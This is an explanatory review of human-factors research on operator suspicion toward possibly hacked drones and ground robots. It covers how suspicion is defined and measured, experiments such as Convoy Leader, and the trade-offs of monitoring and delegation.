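# Operator suspicion of unmanned systems and its effect on human–machine team performance

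## Suspicion, trust and distrust of unmanned systems

Operator suspicion is a temporary state in which a person controlling an unmanned vehicle, such as a drone or a ground robot, thinks that someone may have tampered with the vehicle or the information it sends, and is trying to find out whether this has happened. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, have paid more attention to suspicion as the threat of cyber-attacks on these vehicles has grown. They want to know what causes it, how it changes the way an operator monitors and directs the vehicle, and whether it helps or harms the performance of operator and vehicle as a team.

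Suppose an operator is watching a surveillance drone on two displays. The map shows the drone on its planned route over a town, but the camera shows open fields. Several things could explain this. The satellite receiver may be faulty, the camera may be pointing somewhere the operator does not expect, or the picture may be a minute old. The operator may have misread the map or be looking at the picture from a different drone. Someone may also be spoofing the drone, which means feeding it false signals. False satellite signals would make the drone compute a wrong position, and the map plots whatever position the drone reports.

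Each explanation calls for a different response. An operator who waits while the drone is under attack may lose it, and one who brings it home when the camera is only misaligned ends the mission unnecessarily.

Spoofing of this kind has been demonstrated in tests. *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, describes how a radio signal sent from half a mile away made a drone's satellite receiver register a steady climb when the drone was not climbing, which let the person running the spoofer force it downwards. The best-known real case is less certain. Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone in December 2011, and an Iranian engineer said in an interview that his side had jammed the links to its American operators, leaving the drone in an autopilot mode that steered by satellite position alone. *Drone Hack* reports this account as his claim.

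Operators must judge a drone by the information it sends them, because they cannot go and inspect it. An attacker who can falsify its position may be able to falsify other readings too. *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020) treats this as a threat in its own right, and lists corrupted information and physical decoys among the ways attackers can undermine a pilot's understanding of the situation. The technical report comes from the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a group of American universities with Defense Department funding.

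The operator in the example has one advantage, because the camera does not depend on the satellite signal. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) used this in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, where operators supplemented automatic spoofing detection by comparing the camera view with the drone's position on the map. The experiment showed that people and automation can detect hacking together in this way. Two strategies dominated among the operators, and there was no significant difference between strategies in how often they led to a correct answer. The study's abstract reports detection and behaviour but no measure of suspicion or trust. The method works only as long as the camera picture is genuine.

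### Control modes, teams and performance

How readily an operator notices a mismatch depends on how they control the vehicle. In teleoperation, the operator steers the vehicle remotely by hand. If a push on the stick doesn't produce a turn, the operator finds out within moments. In supervisory control, the vehicle does most of the work automatically, while the operator sets goals, such as a target or a list of waypoints, and steps in when needed. One person can then look after several vehicles, but has fewer chances to notice that one of them is not behaving as expected, because they are no longer constantly giving commands and watching them take effect. A drone shown on the map could be off course for some time before anyone checks its camera.

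A human–machine team consists of the operator, the machine and any automated aids, and is judged by their joint performance. The most important aid here is the Sentinel, which monitors an unmanned vehicle for signs of cyber-attack and alerts the operator. Gay, Horowitz and Kim define the team more narrowly in *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, as one operator plus a Sentinel. The University of Virginia, where researchers developed the technology, said that in flight demonstrations it rapidly detected simulated attacks, reported them and corrected the system's performance. This is the developer's own account, and the university had already licensed the product to a company when it was published.

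Team performance can mean at least three things: the quality of the decision, the time it took, and the mission's outcome. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019), an experiment with a simulated ground vehicle, measured the desirability of the operator's response and the time to respond. An operator who sends the drone home at the first odd picture is quick but may be wrong, while one who spends two minutes comparing road junctions with the map may be right and still score badly on time. Whether the delay matters to the mission depends on what the drone was doing meanwhile. A finding that suspicion "lowers performance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure fell.

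### What state suspicion is

*The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) provides the definition used in this line of research. It defines state suspicion as a person's "simultaneous state of cognitive activity, uncertainty, and perceived malintent" about information that an external agent electronically produces, gathers, sends, analyses or uses. State suspicion is distinct from suspicion propensity, a person's lasting tendency to become suspicious. The paper reviewed work in fields from marketing to neurology and found much written about trust in automation but little about suspicion.

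Uncertainty here includes seeking information as well as lacking it. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation Final Report* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Air Force, describes suspicious users as suspending judgment while they repeatedly gather and weigh information about whether the technology deserves trust. The drone operator who has seen the fields but not yet decided what they mean is in this position.

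Malintent is an outside agent's intention to harm or mislead. The definition requires the operator to perceive it as a possibility, whether or not an attacker exists. An operator can therefore be suspicious of a drone that is working properly, or fail to suspect one that somebody else is flying. The agent may be a hacker, but Calhoun and colleagues also name the technology's developer and the organisation that uses it. Because the drone has no motives of its own, an operator who is suspicious of it is suspicious of a person who may be acting through it.

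Cognitive activity is the work of explaining the discrepancy. The operator thinks of possible causes (the receiver, the camera, a misreading or spoofing) and looks for a way to tell them apart, perhaps by turning the drone towards a distinctive crossroads and checking whether the map and picture still disagree. Calhoun and colleagues stress that this uses up mental resources, which an operator with other vehicles to supervise may not have to spare.

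Operators are suspicious in this sense only if they are uncertain, suspect malintent and are actively thinking about both, all at the same time. An operator who thinks "could be hackers, who knows" and goes back to the other screens meets the first two conditions but not the third, and so is not suspicious. The definition does not specify how much of each part is enough. Bobko (2014), in *The Construct of Suspicion and How It Can Benefit Theories and Models*, offered a first questionnaire for measuring suspicion, and in practice researchers treat it as a matter of degree.

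### Trust, distrust, paranoia and ordinary doubt

Operators can respond differently to the same two displays. One who glances at the fields, assumes that the camera has slewed, and leaves the drone on its route trusts the drone. Trust is the willingness to depend on the machine under risk. This is close to the definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which Lee and See found to be the most widely used in *Trust in Automation* (2004). Lee and See themselves prefer to define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in an uncertain and vulnerable situation, because willingness and action also depend on other things, such as workload and self-confidence. For example, an operator may trust an autopilot but not have time to switch it on.

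Distrust is a settled expectation that a machine will fail or mislead, as when an operator takes over by hand after deciding weeks ago that a drone model's position readings are worthless. Trust is the opposite expectation, and suspicion is a state of suspended judgment. Sinaceur (2010), in *Suspending judgment to create value*, drew this distinction in research on negotiation between people. He treated trust and distrust as positive and negative expectations about another's motives, and suspicion as finding those motives ambiguous. In his experiments, suspicious participants consciously attributed more possible motives to the other party than trusting or distrusting participants did, and in a separate experiment they were more willing to seek information. It is reasonable to expect something similar of an operator weighing explanations for a strange picture from a drone, but a drone is not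 a negotiating partner, and the experiments did not test whether the findings apply to operators and machines.

Calhoun and colleagues, following the organisational literature, treat paranoia as exaggerated and irrational distrust. A paranoid operator who sees the fields is certain that the enemy has the drone, and seeing the crossroads would not change that belief.

Ordinary doubt about reliability differs from suspicion in that the operator does not suppose anyone is behind the fault. A technician who knows that the receiver drops out in one flight out of twenty may be very unsure whether it will do so today, and may think hard about it, without suspecting interference. *The value of distrust* distinguishes the uncertainty of a slot machine, which comes from chance, from uncertainty about what a source intends. It calls the latter state "distrust", though in the terms used here it is nearer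 to suspicion. The difference matters in practice because an attacker might adapt to the operator's checks, while random faults do not.

The literature uses "distrust" inconsistently. Lee and See use it for any trust that falls short of the automation's capabilities, without implying settled hostility. *Trust and distrust in interorganisational relations* ties distrust to beliefs about hidden motives and incompatible values, and reserves "lack of trust" mostly for doubts about competence or reliability. Chen (2025), in *Advancing Theoretical Integration of Distrust*, argues that trust and distrust are not opposite ends of one scale, because a person can withhold trust without actively distrusting. However, *Between map and maze*, a review of work on healthcare AI, found papers that score people on a single scale from complete distrust to complete trust. Such a scale has no position for suspicion,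 so a suspicious operator might mark the midpoint and look the same as an indifferent one.

Bobko and colleagues conclude from their review that trust inhibits suspicion, while distrust can trigger it. An operator who assumes the drone is fine is unlikely to look for other explanations. The effect of distrust is more surprising, because distrust is supposed to be a settled judgment. Presumably an operator can have a low opinion of the machine in general and still be unsure about particular questions, such as whether someone is interfering with it now.

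Some evidence also suggests that suspicion is distinct from low trust. Strang (2020), in *Recognizing Potential Cyberspace Warriors through the Use of Suspicion Propensity Index*, gave questionnaires to experienced US Air Force cyber operators and to airmen with no cyber background. In both groups, higher suspicion propensity was associated with higher scores on a set of cyber mission questions. Trust scores correlated with suspicion propensity but did not appear to predict the mission scores. If suspicion were only low trust, one would expect the two measures to predict those scores about equally well. The study supports the distinction, but it doesn't show how a suspicious operator performs with a vehicle, because it measured a lasting tendency rather than the temporary state and its outcome was a written exercise.

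### Attacks, alerts and dependence on the machine

A Sentinel gives the drone operator a second source of evidence, which can also be wrong. There are four possible cases, because an attack may or may not be happening and the Sentinel may or may not issue an alert.

| | The Sentinel sends an alert | The Sentinel sends no alert |
|---|---|---|
| **An attack is under way** | Correct alert: the operator should act on it | Missed attack (false negative): the operator has to notice unaided |
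| **There is no attack** | False alarm (false positive): the operator should find nothing wrong and carry on | Correct silence: the operator should carry on |

The operator can see which column applies and what the map and camera show, but never which row applies. If the camera shows fields and there is no alert, the system may have missed an attack, or there may have been no attack and the camera is crooked.

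Researchers have separate names for the operator's response in each column. Compliance means acting on an alert, and reliance, in its narrow sense, means assuming that all is well when there is no alert. An operator can be strong in one and weak in the other, for example by acting on every alert but still checking the camera every minute in case the Sentinel has missed something.

Operators over-rely on automation when they depend on it for more than it can deliver. Lee and See discuss this as misuse and give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. This closely resembles the drone case, except that there was no attacker. Disuse is the opposite failure, in which people reject automation that would have helped them, as some paper mill operators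 did with automated controllers.

Calibrated trust, which matches how dependable the machine is in the situation at hand, ought to prevent both. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust, in their sense of the word, below it. They also define resolution as how finely trust follows differences in capability. Resolution is poor when a large change in what the automation can do barely changes the operator's trust. Specificity, in their terms, is whether trust attaches to particular parts and functions or to the machine as a whole. With high specificity, the drone operator can stop trusting the satellite position but still trust the camera and the fuel gauge.

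An attack makes trust harder to calibrate because it can change how reliable the machine is without the operator knowing. Trust justified by a hundred uneventful flights can become overtrust as soon as someone starts transmitting false signals. The operator's past experience gives no warning of this, so something else has to prompt them to reassess their trust, and suspicion may be one such prompt. There is little evidence on how well it works, because most experiments on operators and automation have measured trust, and a low trust score could equally result from suspicion, distrust or doubt about reliability.

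Military operators normally learn to trust their systems rather than suspect them, as Gay and colleagues note in the ground vehicle study. Whether that training serves them badly depends on how suspicion affects human–machine team performance, which is disputed. One view is that suspicion harms the team by making its decisions slower and worse. Another is that it protects the mission, because a suspicious operator may catch an attack that the Sentinel misses. A third is that suspicion helps when it is based on evidence and the operator quickly confirms or dismisses it.

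## What makes an operator suspicious

Two operators may see the same mismatch between a drone's map position and its camera picture, and only one may become suspicious. Bobko and colleagues proposed a three-stage model in 2014 that could explain the difference. The operator notices cues in the situation, interprets them in light of experience and personality, and may then become suspicious, which has its own effects. The links between the stages were propositions, and researchers have since tested some of them, mostly on students doing computer tasks.

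### From a cue to a suspicious state

Strang describes three kinds of cue in the model's first stage. The first is negative discrepancies, which are differences between what users expect a system to do and what it does, such as fields on the camera when the map shows a town. The second is missing information, such as when a drone stops sending its altitude or its video cuts out for a minute as it turns. The third is features of the interface, such as poor video quality or slow responses. Much of the evidence behind these cues comes from other settings. For instance, people who thought a policy left out information were more likely to suspect hidden motives behind it. The research on video quality and response time was about trust, so it bears on suspicion only indirectly.

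A cue works by violating an expectation, so its effect should depend on what the operator already knows. Someone who has flown the drone for years knows how much its video normally lags and will notice when the lag doubles. A novice may notice nothing unusual, or may find everything strange. In the ground vehicle experiment by Gay and colleagues, an alert from a Sentinel alone did not raise suspicion, even though it seems like an obvious cue.

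In the second stage, personal characteristics filter the cue. Strang lists earlier experiences, willingness to rely on automated systems, general readiness to trust, and spare mental capacity. Calhoun and colleagues add intelligence, creativity, faith in humanity and "need for cognition", which is roughly how much someone enjoys thinking. An operator who lost a drone to jamming last year will probably interpret the fields on the camera differently from one who has only seen cameras slip.

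The third stage is suspicion itself and the immediate reactions that accompany it, which according to Strang include stress, emotional arousal and a sense of heavier mental load. This makes the model partly circular, because spare mental capacity is one of the things that lets a person become suspicious. If that is right, an operator busy working out what is wrong with one drone may be less able to become suspicious of another.

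The model doesn't specify how large a discrepancy must be to raise suspicion. Calhoun and colleagues describe a study, with data from more than 300 people, based on the hypothesis that suspicion rises with the size of a discrepancy and then falls. They had only initial analyses at the time of their report. A likely reason for the predicted fall is that a very large discrepancy leaves little uncertainty. If the map showed the drone over a town while the camera showed open sea, the operator might immediately conclude that the position was false rather than become suspicious.

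*Enhancing the understanding of suspicion development across time* (Barelka, Bobko and Wesselmann, 2023) reports two experiments in a virtual setting. Discrepancies raised suspicion. The participants' goal (social or performance) and their impulsiveness also affected it, which fits the idea that people filter cues before becoming suspicious.

### Measuring the state and the tendency

The state scale that Bobko published in 2014 has 20 statements. Respondents rate how far they agree with each one, thinking back over something they have just done. Six of the statements measure perceived malintent (for example, "I felt like I was being taken advantage of"), five measure uncertainty and four measure cognitive activity. The other five measure suspicion in general, such as whether the respondent was on their guard.

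According to Calhoun and colleagues, the scale's developers collected items from earlier research and interviewed five undergraduates about a time they became suspicious while using a computer. They tried a first version on 52 bank employees and then revised it. Researchers can change the wording to suit their task, and many have used only some of the items, sometimes as few as three. Scores from different experiments are therefore hard to compare.

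Timing is also a problem, because the three parts of suspicion have to occur together but respondents rate a whole episode after it has ended. An operator who was puzzled for the first minute and became convinced of an attack in the second could agree with items about all three parts without ever having experienced them at the same time.

The Suspicion Propensity Index measures the lasting tendency. It has 11 short scenarios, each followed by four possible reactions, and respondents rate how accurately each reaction describes them. In one scenario, a computer runs slower than normal during a search. The reactions are:

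- carrying on, because it is probably nothing (trust)
- trying to think of reasons for the slowness (uncertainty and cognitive activity)
- worrying that someone is trying to hack the computer (uncertainty and malintent)
- being certain that something is very wrong and shutting the computer down (paranoia)

No single reaction contains all three parts of suspicion, so a researcher has to infer all three from high ratings on two separate reactions. Most scenarios are about people, such as a car salesman recommending a more expensive model or a teenage son going straight to his room. The slow computer is one of the few that resemble an operator's problem with a machine.

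More than 500 students at Wright State University in Ohio completed an early version of the index. Calhoun and colleagues report that its scores were acceptably consistent and rose with paranoia, neuroticism and negative mood. The index's developers had expected the link with paranoia, but it is a little awkward because they wrote the index to distinguish suspicion from paranoia. In a study of programmers deciding whether to reuse software, people with higher scores were more suspicious at the start. A planned test of whether the index predicts who will spot phishing had been postponed. That test would have been closer to the case of cyber-attacks on vehicles.

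Strang compared 57 cyber personnel with 65 other airmen. The cyber group scored higher on the index, and their suspicion was more closely related to years of service. Strang takes this as a sign that cyber operators become more suspicious over time. But the study didn't follow the same people through their careers, so it may instead be that more suspicious people stay in the job longer. Anyone who wants to select operators by suspicion propensity would need to know which explanation is right.

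An operator with a high tendency toward suspicion may not be suspicious on a given day. Olson (2009), in *The Development of IT Suspicion as a Construct and Subsequent Measure*, tried to measure suspicion of information technology before either questionnaire existed. In his pilot study, participants answered questions about their general tendency, did a laptop exercise designed to make them suspicious, and then answered questions about their state. Tendency and state were independent. The pilot was small and used a different questionnaire, so it is not direct evidence against the index.

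### The Convoy Leader experiment

Calhoun and colleagues report the most detailed test of the model, an experiment at Wright State University. The 261 participants, psychology undergraduates with an average age of 20, played Convoy Leader, a simulation in which they chose routes for a military convoy through a city. For each decision, they saw a map showing three possible routes, the sites of earlier bombs and areas of recent hostile activity. They also saw figures for each route, such as its length, traffic density and road quality.

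An adviser called the Automated Route Management System (ARMS) recommended one of the routes by voice and text. During training, the researchers warned every student that enemy agents might have hacked ARMS and that this could make it unreliable. The students then made two practice decisions and six that counted. After each one, they learned whether their chosen route was the best, acceptable or bad.

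The researchers varied the quality of the advice. ARMS always recommended the best route to some students and the worst route to others. It recommended the best route twice, the middle one twice and the worst twice to a third group.

They also varied cognitive load, or how much mental work the students had to do at once. Some students had unlimited time. Others either had a limit of 15 seconds per decision or had to calculate the fuel each route needed by dividing distance by fuel efficiency by hand. The most heavily loaded students had to do both.

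Each student completed the 20-item suspicion scale only once, after the first, third or last of the six decisions, because the researchers feared that repeated questions about suspicion would make people suspicious.

They predicted that mixed advice would cause the most suspicion, reasoning that someone who always gets bad advice knows what to expect, while someone who gets both good and bad advice has to keep wondering. Instead, suspicion was highest among students whose advice was always bad, lowest among those whose advice was always good, and generally in between for those who received a mixture.

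| What the researchers tested | Result for overall suspicion | Results for its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of advice | Higher with worse advice (F = 7.37, eta squared .05) | Malintent (.11) and uncertainty (.04) differed between groups; cognitive activity and general suspicion did not |
| Cognitive load | Slightly lower with more load (F = 3.62, eta squared .03) | Cognitive activity (.03) and general suspicion (.02) differed; malintent and uncertainty did not |
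| Propensity to trust | Lower in more trusting people | Correlations between -.15 and -.21 for overall suspicion and every part except uncertainty |

F compares the differences between groups with the spread of scores within them, and eta squared is the share of the variation in scores associated with the experimental condition. Advice quality accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in overall suspicion and 11 per cent of the variation in perceived malintent. The correlations with propensity to trust correspond to 2 to 4 per cent of the variation. Apart from the effect on malintent, these effects are small, and most of the variation between students had other causes.

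Calhoun and colleagues conclude that the quality of a system's performance matters more for suspicion than its consistency. Another explanation is that the students took consistently bad advice as a sign of sabotage. An adviser choosing at random among three routes would pick the worst one six times in a row only once in 729 attempts. ARMS's unbroken run of bad advice therefore implied that it could identify the worst route, and the students had just heard that an enemy might control the system. If they were reacting to this pattern rather than to poor performance itself, an adviser that made more ordinary mistakes might have caused less suspicion. The large effect on malintent fits this explanation, but the experiment can't confirm it because every student received the warning about hacking. A group without the warning would have shown how much it contributed to suspicion.

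Advice quality made no significant difference to students' answers on the general suspicion items, the most direct measure of whether they were suspicious, or to how much they reported thinking about what was going on. Bad advice made students more inclined to believe that ARMS was misleading them and less sure what was happening, but there is no good evidence that it made them investigate more.

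The study's discussion section reports that load was negatively related to perceived malintent, but its results section reports no significant effect. The statistics should take precedence. If load reduced all the parts of suspicion, a busy operator would simply be less suspicious. The statistics instead suggest that busy students thought less about possible explanations but were about as ready as anyone else to believe that someone was misleading them.

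The researchers had also expected heavy load to make students more alike in their suspicion and to weaken the influence of advice quality and propensity to trust, but it did neither. They suggest that being suspicious may take less mental effort than the 2014 model assumes, or that the load was too light. A student could have ignored the fuel calculation and concentrated on the route, whereas a drone operator usually can't ignore the other aircraft for long.

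The experiment studied suspicion of an automated adviser, and students who ignored ARMS could still use the map and the route figures. They also got immediate feedback on every choice, which operators in the field often lack. Someone supervising a drone may not find out for hours whether its reported position was right, so bad information might take much longer to arouse suspicion. The researchers scored the students' route choices to check that the difference in advice had worked, but none of their hypotheses concerned whether suspicious students chose better routes.

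### Does the scale measure suspicion or distrust?

A student who decided by the fourth bad recommendation that ARMS was worthless had moved from suspicion to distrust. The scale ought to distinguish the two, because a distrustful person should score high on malintent and low on uncertainty.

In the Convoy Leader data, however, students who scored high on one of the four groups of items tended to score high on the others, with correlations from .57 to .78. Some overlap is expected, since suspicion is supposed to involve the three parts together, but the same pattern would appear if students were mainly expressing how much they disliked ARMS.

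The researchers tested whether the answers fell into four separate groups, as the scale's design implies. A four-group model fitted the data better than two alternatives that treated suspicion as a single factor. This gives the scale some support, though the researchers considered the fit only marginal. The comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is perfect, was .85, below the usual minimum of .90. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), where lower is better, was .09, slightly above the usual limit of .08.

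The wording of the malintent items may be part of the problem. Four of the six are reverse-scored statements of confidence, such as "I had confidence in the integrity of the whole process". Anyone who disagrees with them scores higher on malintent, whatever their reason. A student who thought ARMS was badly programmed could disagree with that statement as strongly as one who thought the enemy had hacked it.

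The overall score averages all 20 items, which hides the difference. Suppose one student is certain that the enemy controls ARMS. She gives the maximum of 7 on every malintent and general suspicion item and the minimum of 1 on every uncertainty and cognitive activity item, for an average of 4.3. Another student is moderately unsure, moderately worried about hackers and still thinking about it, so he gives every item a 4. His average of 4.0 is lower than hers, even though he fits the definition of suspicion better.

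Studies of trust, distrust and suspicion as lasting traits show a similar overlap. In *A Bifactor Model of Trait Trust, Distrust, and Suspicion*, Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues (2022) compared several models of how people answer questionnaires on these traits, and the best one included a general factor common to all three. A bifactor model also allows for what is specific to each trait, so the three need not be identical, but a good part of what a suspicion questionnaire measures may be a broader attitude to other people.

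*Do you still trust me?* (Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation of .56 between suspicion propensity and a general tendency to distrust. The study used a short set of direct statements, such as "I am naturally suspicious", instead of the 11 scenarios. Answers to the statements were not very consistent with one another, with a reliability of .38 where .70 is a common minimum, so the correlation is an imprecise estimate.

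There is better evidence that suspicion differs from judgments of trustworthiness. *The dynamic interplay of trustworthiness and state suspicion in teams over time* measured both repeatedly and found them separate but modestly related. Ratings of trustworthiness did not appear to influence later suspicion, which is surprising if trust inhibits suspicion, as Bobko and colleagues propose. Early suspicion may have influenced how trustworthy people seemed in the next session, but that result was only marginally significant. The study does not establish whether suspicion differs from distrust, because judging someone less trustworthy is not the same as expecting harm from them.

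The most useful test would give both the suspicion scale and a distrust scale to people with reason to be unsure about a machine and to people with good evidence that it was compromised. The Convoy Leader experiment had no distrust scale. When a study reports only an overall suspicion score, it is safer to read the score as a mixture of suspicion and distrust. When researchers also report the uncertainty and cognitive activity items, it is better to look at those.

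### How suspicion changes over time

If suspicion takes mental effort, people should be unable to sustain it for long. Khazon tested this in doctoral research with about 370 participants, using a version of the state scale and a thought-listing task. Calhoun and colleagues report preliminary findings that suspicion rose, levelled off and then declined.

A decline in suspicion is good if the operator has checked the drone's position against a road junction and found it correct, but bad if the operator has grown tired of checking while the attack continues. Khazon expected people to lose the ability or motivation to stay suspicious. An operator who simply gets used to a strange picture would show the same falling score as one who has explained it.

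Gibson and colleagues examined how a sudden change in a partner's behaviour affected suspicion. In their experiment, 49 students lent money to a "runner", who collected boxes in a virtual maze and promised to return the loan with half the earnings. The runner was either another person or a small humanoid robot called Nao, though the researchers had recorded all the runner's actions in advance. The runner kept its promise in the first three rounds, returned less than promised in the next two, and paid in full in the last. The students rated their trust and suspicion after every round.

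Suspicion rose by 1.04 points after the first broken promise, and trust fell by 1.06. Trust fell further in the next round, while suspicion did not change significantly. Suspicion had shown no significant upward trend before the broken promise, even though the students had answered the same questions several times. This slightly eases the Convoy Leader team's worry that asking people about suspicion makes them suspicious. The experiment can't show whether suspicion faded once the runner paid in full again, because the statistical model didn't work when the last round was included.

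The students were no more suspicious of the robot than of the human, possibly because the researchers had described the robot's behavior as "self-preserving", which gave it something like a motive for keeping the money. Operators have no such reason to think that a drone has a motive. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest difference.

Earlier events can also affect suspicion. When Barelka and colleagues introduced discrepancies and then removed them, they found a contrast effect, in which people's suspicion depended on their earlier experience as well as the current situation. An operator who has just dealt with a spoofed drone might therefore judge the next, normal drone differently from a colleague coming on shift.

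Calhoun and colleagues list only a planned study of whether suspicion carries over from one task to another, for which data collection had yet to begin. Some participants would play Bang!, a game that encourages suspicion, and others would play President, which doesn't, before both groups did an unrelated task. The same list includes an experiment on whether some personalities stay suspicious for longer after the cause has gone. Participants searched the web while screens flashed, pages loaded slowly and screams came from nearby corridors. The researchers had collected data, but the list gives no findings.

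### How suspicion spreads in a group

Many operators work with others, and a colleague's remark may determine how they interpret an odd reading. Calhoun and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 31 participants watched videos of students explaining their test scores, without knowing which of the students had cheated. Participants became significantly more suspicious after discussing the videos in a group, particularly when an accomplice of the researchers in the group voiced suspicion, and the effects were large.

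Psychologists call this group polarisation, in which discussion pushes people further in the direction they were already leaning. With 31 participants, the size of the effect is uncertain, and they were judging other people's honesty rather than machines. If the same thing happens in a drone crew, one member's doubt could help the others notice an attack, but it could equally lead them all to blame hackers for a crooked camera. The summary covers how suspicious the participants became, but not whether they got better at telling who had cheated, which would matter most to a crew.

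### Signs of suspicion in the brain

Questionnaires interrupt the work or come after it, so researchers have looked for physical signs they could record while a person is busy. Their main method is functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines near-infrared light into the head and measures how much comes back out. Changes in the returning light show changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain, which indicate how active that area is.

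*Using Noninvasive Brain Measurement to Explore the Psychological Effects of Computer Malfunctions* (Hirshfield, 2014) reports a finished experiment with this method. Participants did a series of web searches while wearing fNIRS sensors and sensors that measured the electrical properties of their skin, a common sign of emotional arousal. The researchers introduced two computer malfunctions during the sessions and gave participants questionnaires after each session. The changes that the sensors recorded in participants' thinking and emotions correlated with how suspicious and trusting they reported being.

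These changes in brain activity might reflect frustration or mental effort rather than suspicion, because a malfunctioning computer is annoying and makes a search harder. To separate these explanations, the experiment would need to compare two equally troublesome faults, only one of which looked deliberate. Operators have to make the same distinction when they decide whether a receiver has failed or someone is interfering with it.

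Another fNIRS study came closer to separating suspicion from mere trouble. Ten people watched video chats from a partner while a text told them to be either suspicious or trusting. The researchers expected activity in brain areas used to work out what others are thinking, which would make sense if suspicion is about someone's intentions. Calhoun and colleagues report that the data had been analyzed and a paper drafted, but they give no results. Further experiments to record brain activity during computer and telephone phishing attacks were still being planned.

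Researchers in the same programme built a device that takes fNIRS readings from 0.6 metres away, so that operators would not have to wear head sensors. They tested it by restricting blood flow in people's arms and legs, asking them to hold their breath, and giving them demanding tasks, but they did not test whether it could detect suspicion.

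## How suspicion changes monitoring and delegation

An operator who suspects that someone is interfering with a drone has to decide how often to check it (monitoring) and whether to let it keep acting on its own (delegation). The operator can change one without the other. For example, they might leave the drone on its route but compare its camera feed with the map every few seconds, or order it home at once without checking further.

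Suspicion and distrust should affect monitoring and delegation differently. A suspicious operator needs information, so they will most likely monitor the drone more closely. Distrust is a reason to take tasks away from the drone, but not to keep studying it. Most experiments can't confirm this because they record what people do with an unreliable machine but don't measure whether those people are suspicious.

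### From suspicion to an order

The mildest response to suspicion is to check the drone's own readings rather than an automated aid's assessment of them. This takes a few seconds, but it won't expose a falsified position. Checking the camera image against the map is safer but takes longer, since the operator has to recognise a landmark and find it on the map.

Other responses limit what the drone may do. Suppose the drone has found a truck that matches its target and is about to follow it. The operator might delay consent while checking whether it is the right truck. The delay keeps the drone where it is if engineers have set it to wait for approval, but if they have set it to go ahead unless the operator objects within ten seconds, it will follow the truck when that time runs out, even if the operator is still checking.

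Taking manual control replaces the autopilot's decisions with the operator's but does not correct the instruments. If the map shows the vehicle in the wrong position, the operator will steer it to the wrong place. Manual flying also takes most of the operator's attention, leaving any other vehicles largely unsupervised.

Recalling the drone ends the mission and may not be safe. A drone that navigates home by satellite will follow false signals, so an operator who doubts the position readings needs another way to bring it back, such as flying by landmarks seen on the camera. An operator who doubts only the camera can let the drone navigate as usual.

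### What checking costs

Suppose an operator checks each vehicle every 60 seconds and each check takes 5 seconds. Checking then takes about 8 per cent of the operator's time per vehicle. A fault can begin at any moment between checks, so it goes unseen for 30 seconds on average. If the operator checks every 20 seconds, the average falls to 10 seconds, but checking takes 25 per cent of the operator's time per vehicle.

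| Schedule for 5-second checks | Average time a fault goes unseen | Operator's time, one vehicle | Operator's time, four vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 8% | 33% |
| Every 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 25% | 100% |
| One vehicle every 20 seconds, three every 60 seconds | 10 seconds for the first vehicle, 30 for the rest | – | 50% |

An operator who checks each of four vehicles every 20 seconds has no time for anything else. An operator who suspects only one of them can check that one every 20 seconds and still have half the time free.

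If an operator checks each of *n* vehicles every *T* seconds and each check takes *c* seconds, checking takes up a share *nc/T* of the operator's time, and a fault goes unseen for *T*/2 seconds on average. The product of the two is *nc*/2 whatever the interval, so changing the interval can reduce the delay or the work, but not both. Halving the delay doubles the work. With 5-second checks, going from a check every 20 seconds to one every 10 would take up another 25 per cent of the operator's time per vehicle and shorten the average delay by 5 seconds.

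This assumes that every check reveals the fault. If each check has only a chance *p* of doing so, the operator needs 1/*p* checks on average, and the average delay becomes *T*(1/*p* − 1/2). An operator who checks every 20 seconds, with a one-in-two chance of catching the fault each time, will take 30 seconds on average to find it. One reliable check a minute would give the same average delay with a third as many checks.

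What a suspicious operator checks may matter more than how often they check. If an unmanned system's position is spoofed, repeated glances at the map may never reveal it, because the map plots the false position. Comparing the camera view with the map for 15 seconds once a minute can reveal the deception, and it takes the same 25 per cent of the operator's time as a 5-second glance at the map every 20 seconds.

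People's use of automation changes during a mission. In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber (2019) found that dependence on automation declined over time in a surveillance task with several drones. This decline need not reflect growing suspicion, since the study was about vigilance and fatigue, and people can change how they divide up their work without thinking that anyone is deceiving them. Participants' temporary states predicted their performance, while their lasting traits did not, and highly distressed participants did worse in the more demanding conditions. Distress is not suspicion, but the result is a reason for caution about choosing operators by a lasting trait such as suspicion propensity.

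Pilots in crewed aircraft face a similar problem when an autopilot manoeuvres the plane while they handle other combat tasks. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) explores ways to guide how pilots divide their attention and to influence their trust without adding much workload. A display that helped a pilot decide when to check the autopilot might also help a drone operator, provided an attacker couldn't falsify the display too.

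### When alarms are wrong

The most detailed evidence on checking comes from experiments at the University of Illinois with an alarm that monitored a simulated drone's system gauges. The alarm detected equipment failures, roughly as a Sentinel detects cyber-attacks. The researchers made it err in different ways and recorded how people responded. The results show how people depended on the alarm, which suggests something about their trust or distrust. The experiments did not test suspicion, because the failures in the scenario were technical faults rather than deliberate acts.

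Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, ran two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a drone through a series of mission legs, searched for targets and watched for system failures. When the alarm was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that false alarms reduce compliance, misses reduce reliance, and the two effects are relatively independent.

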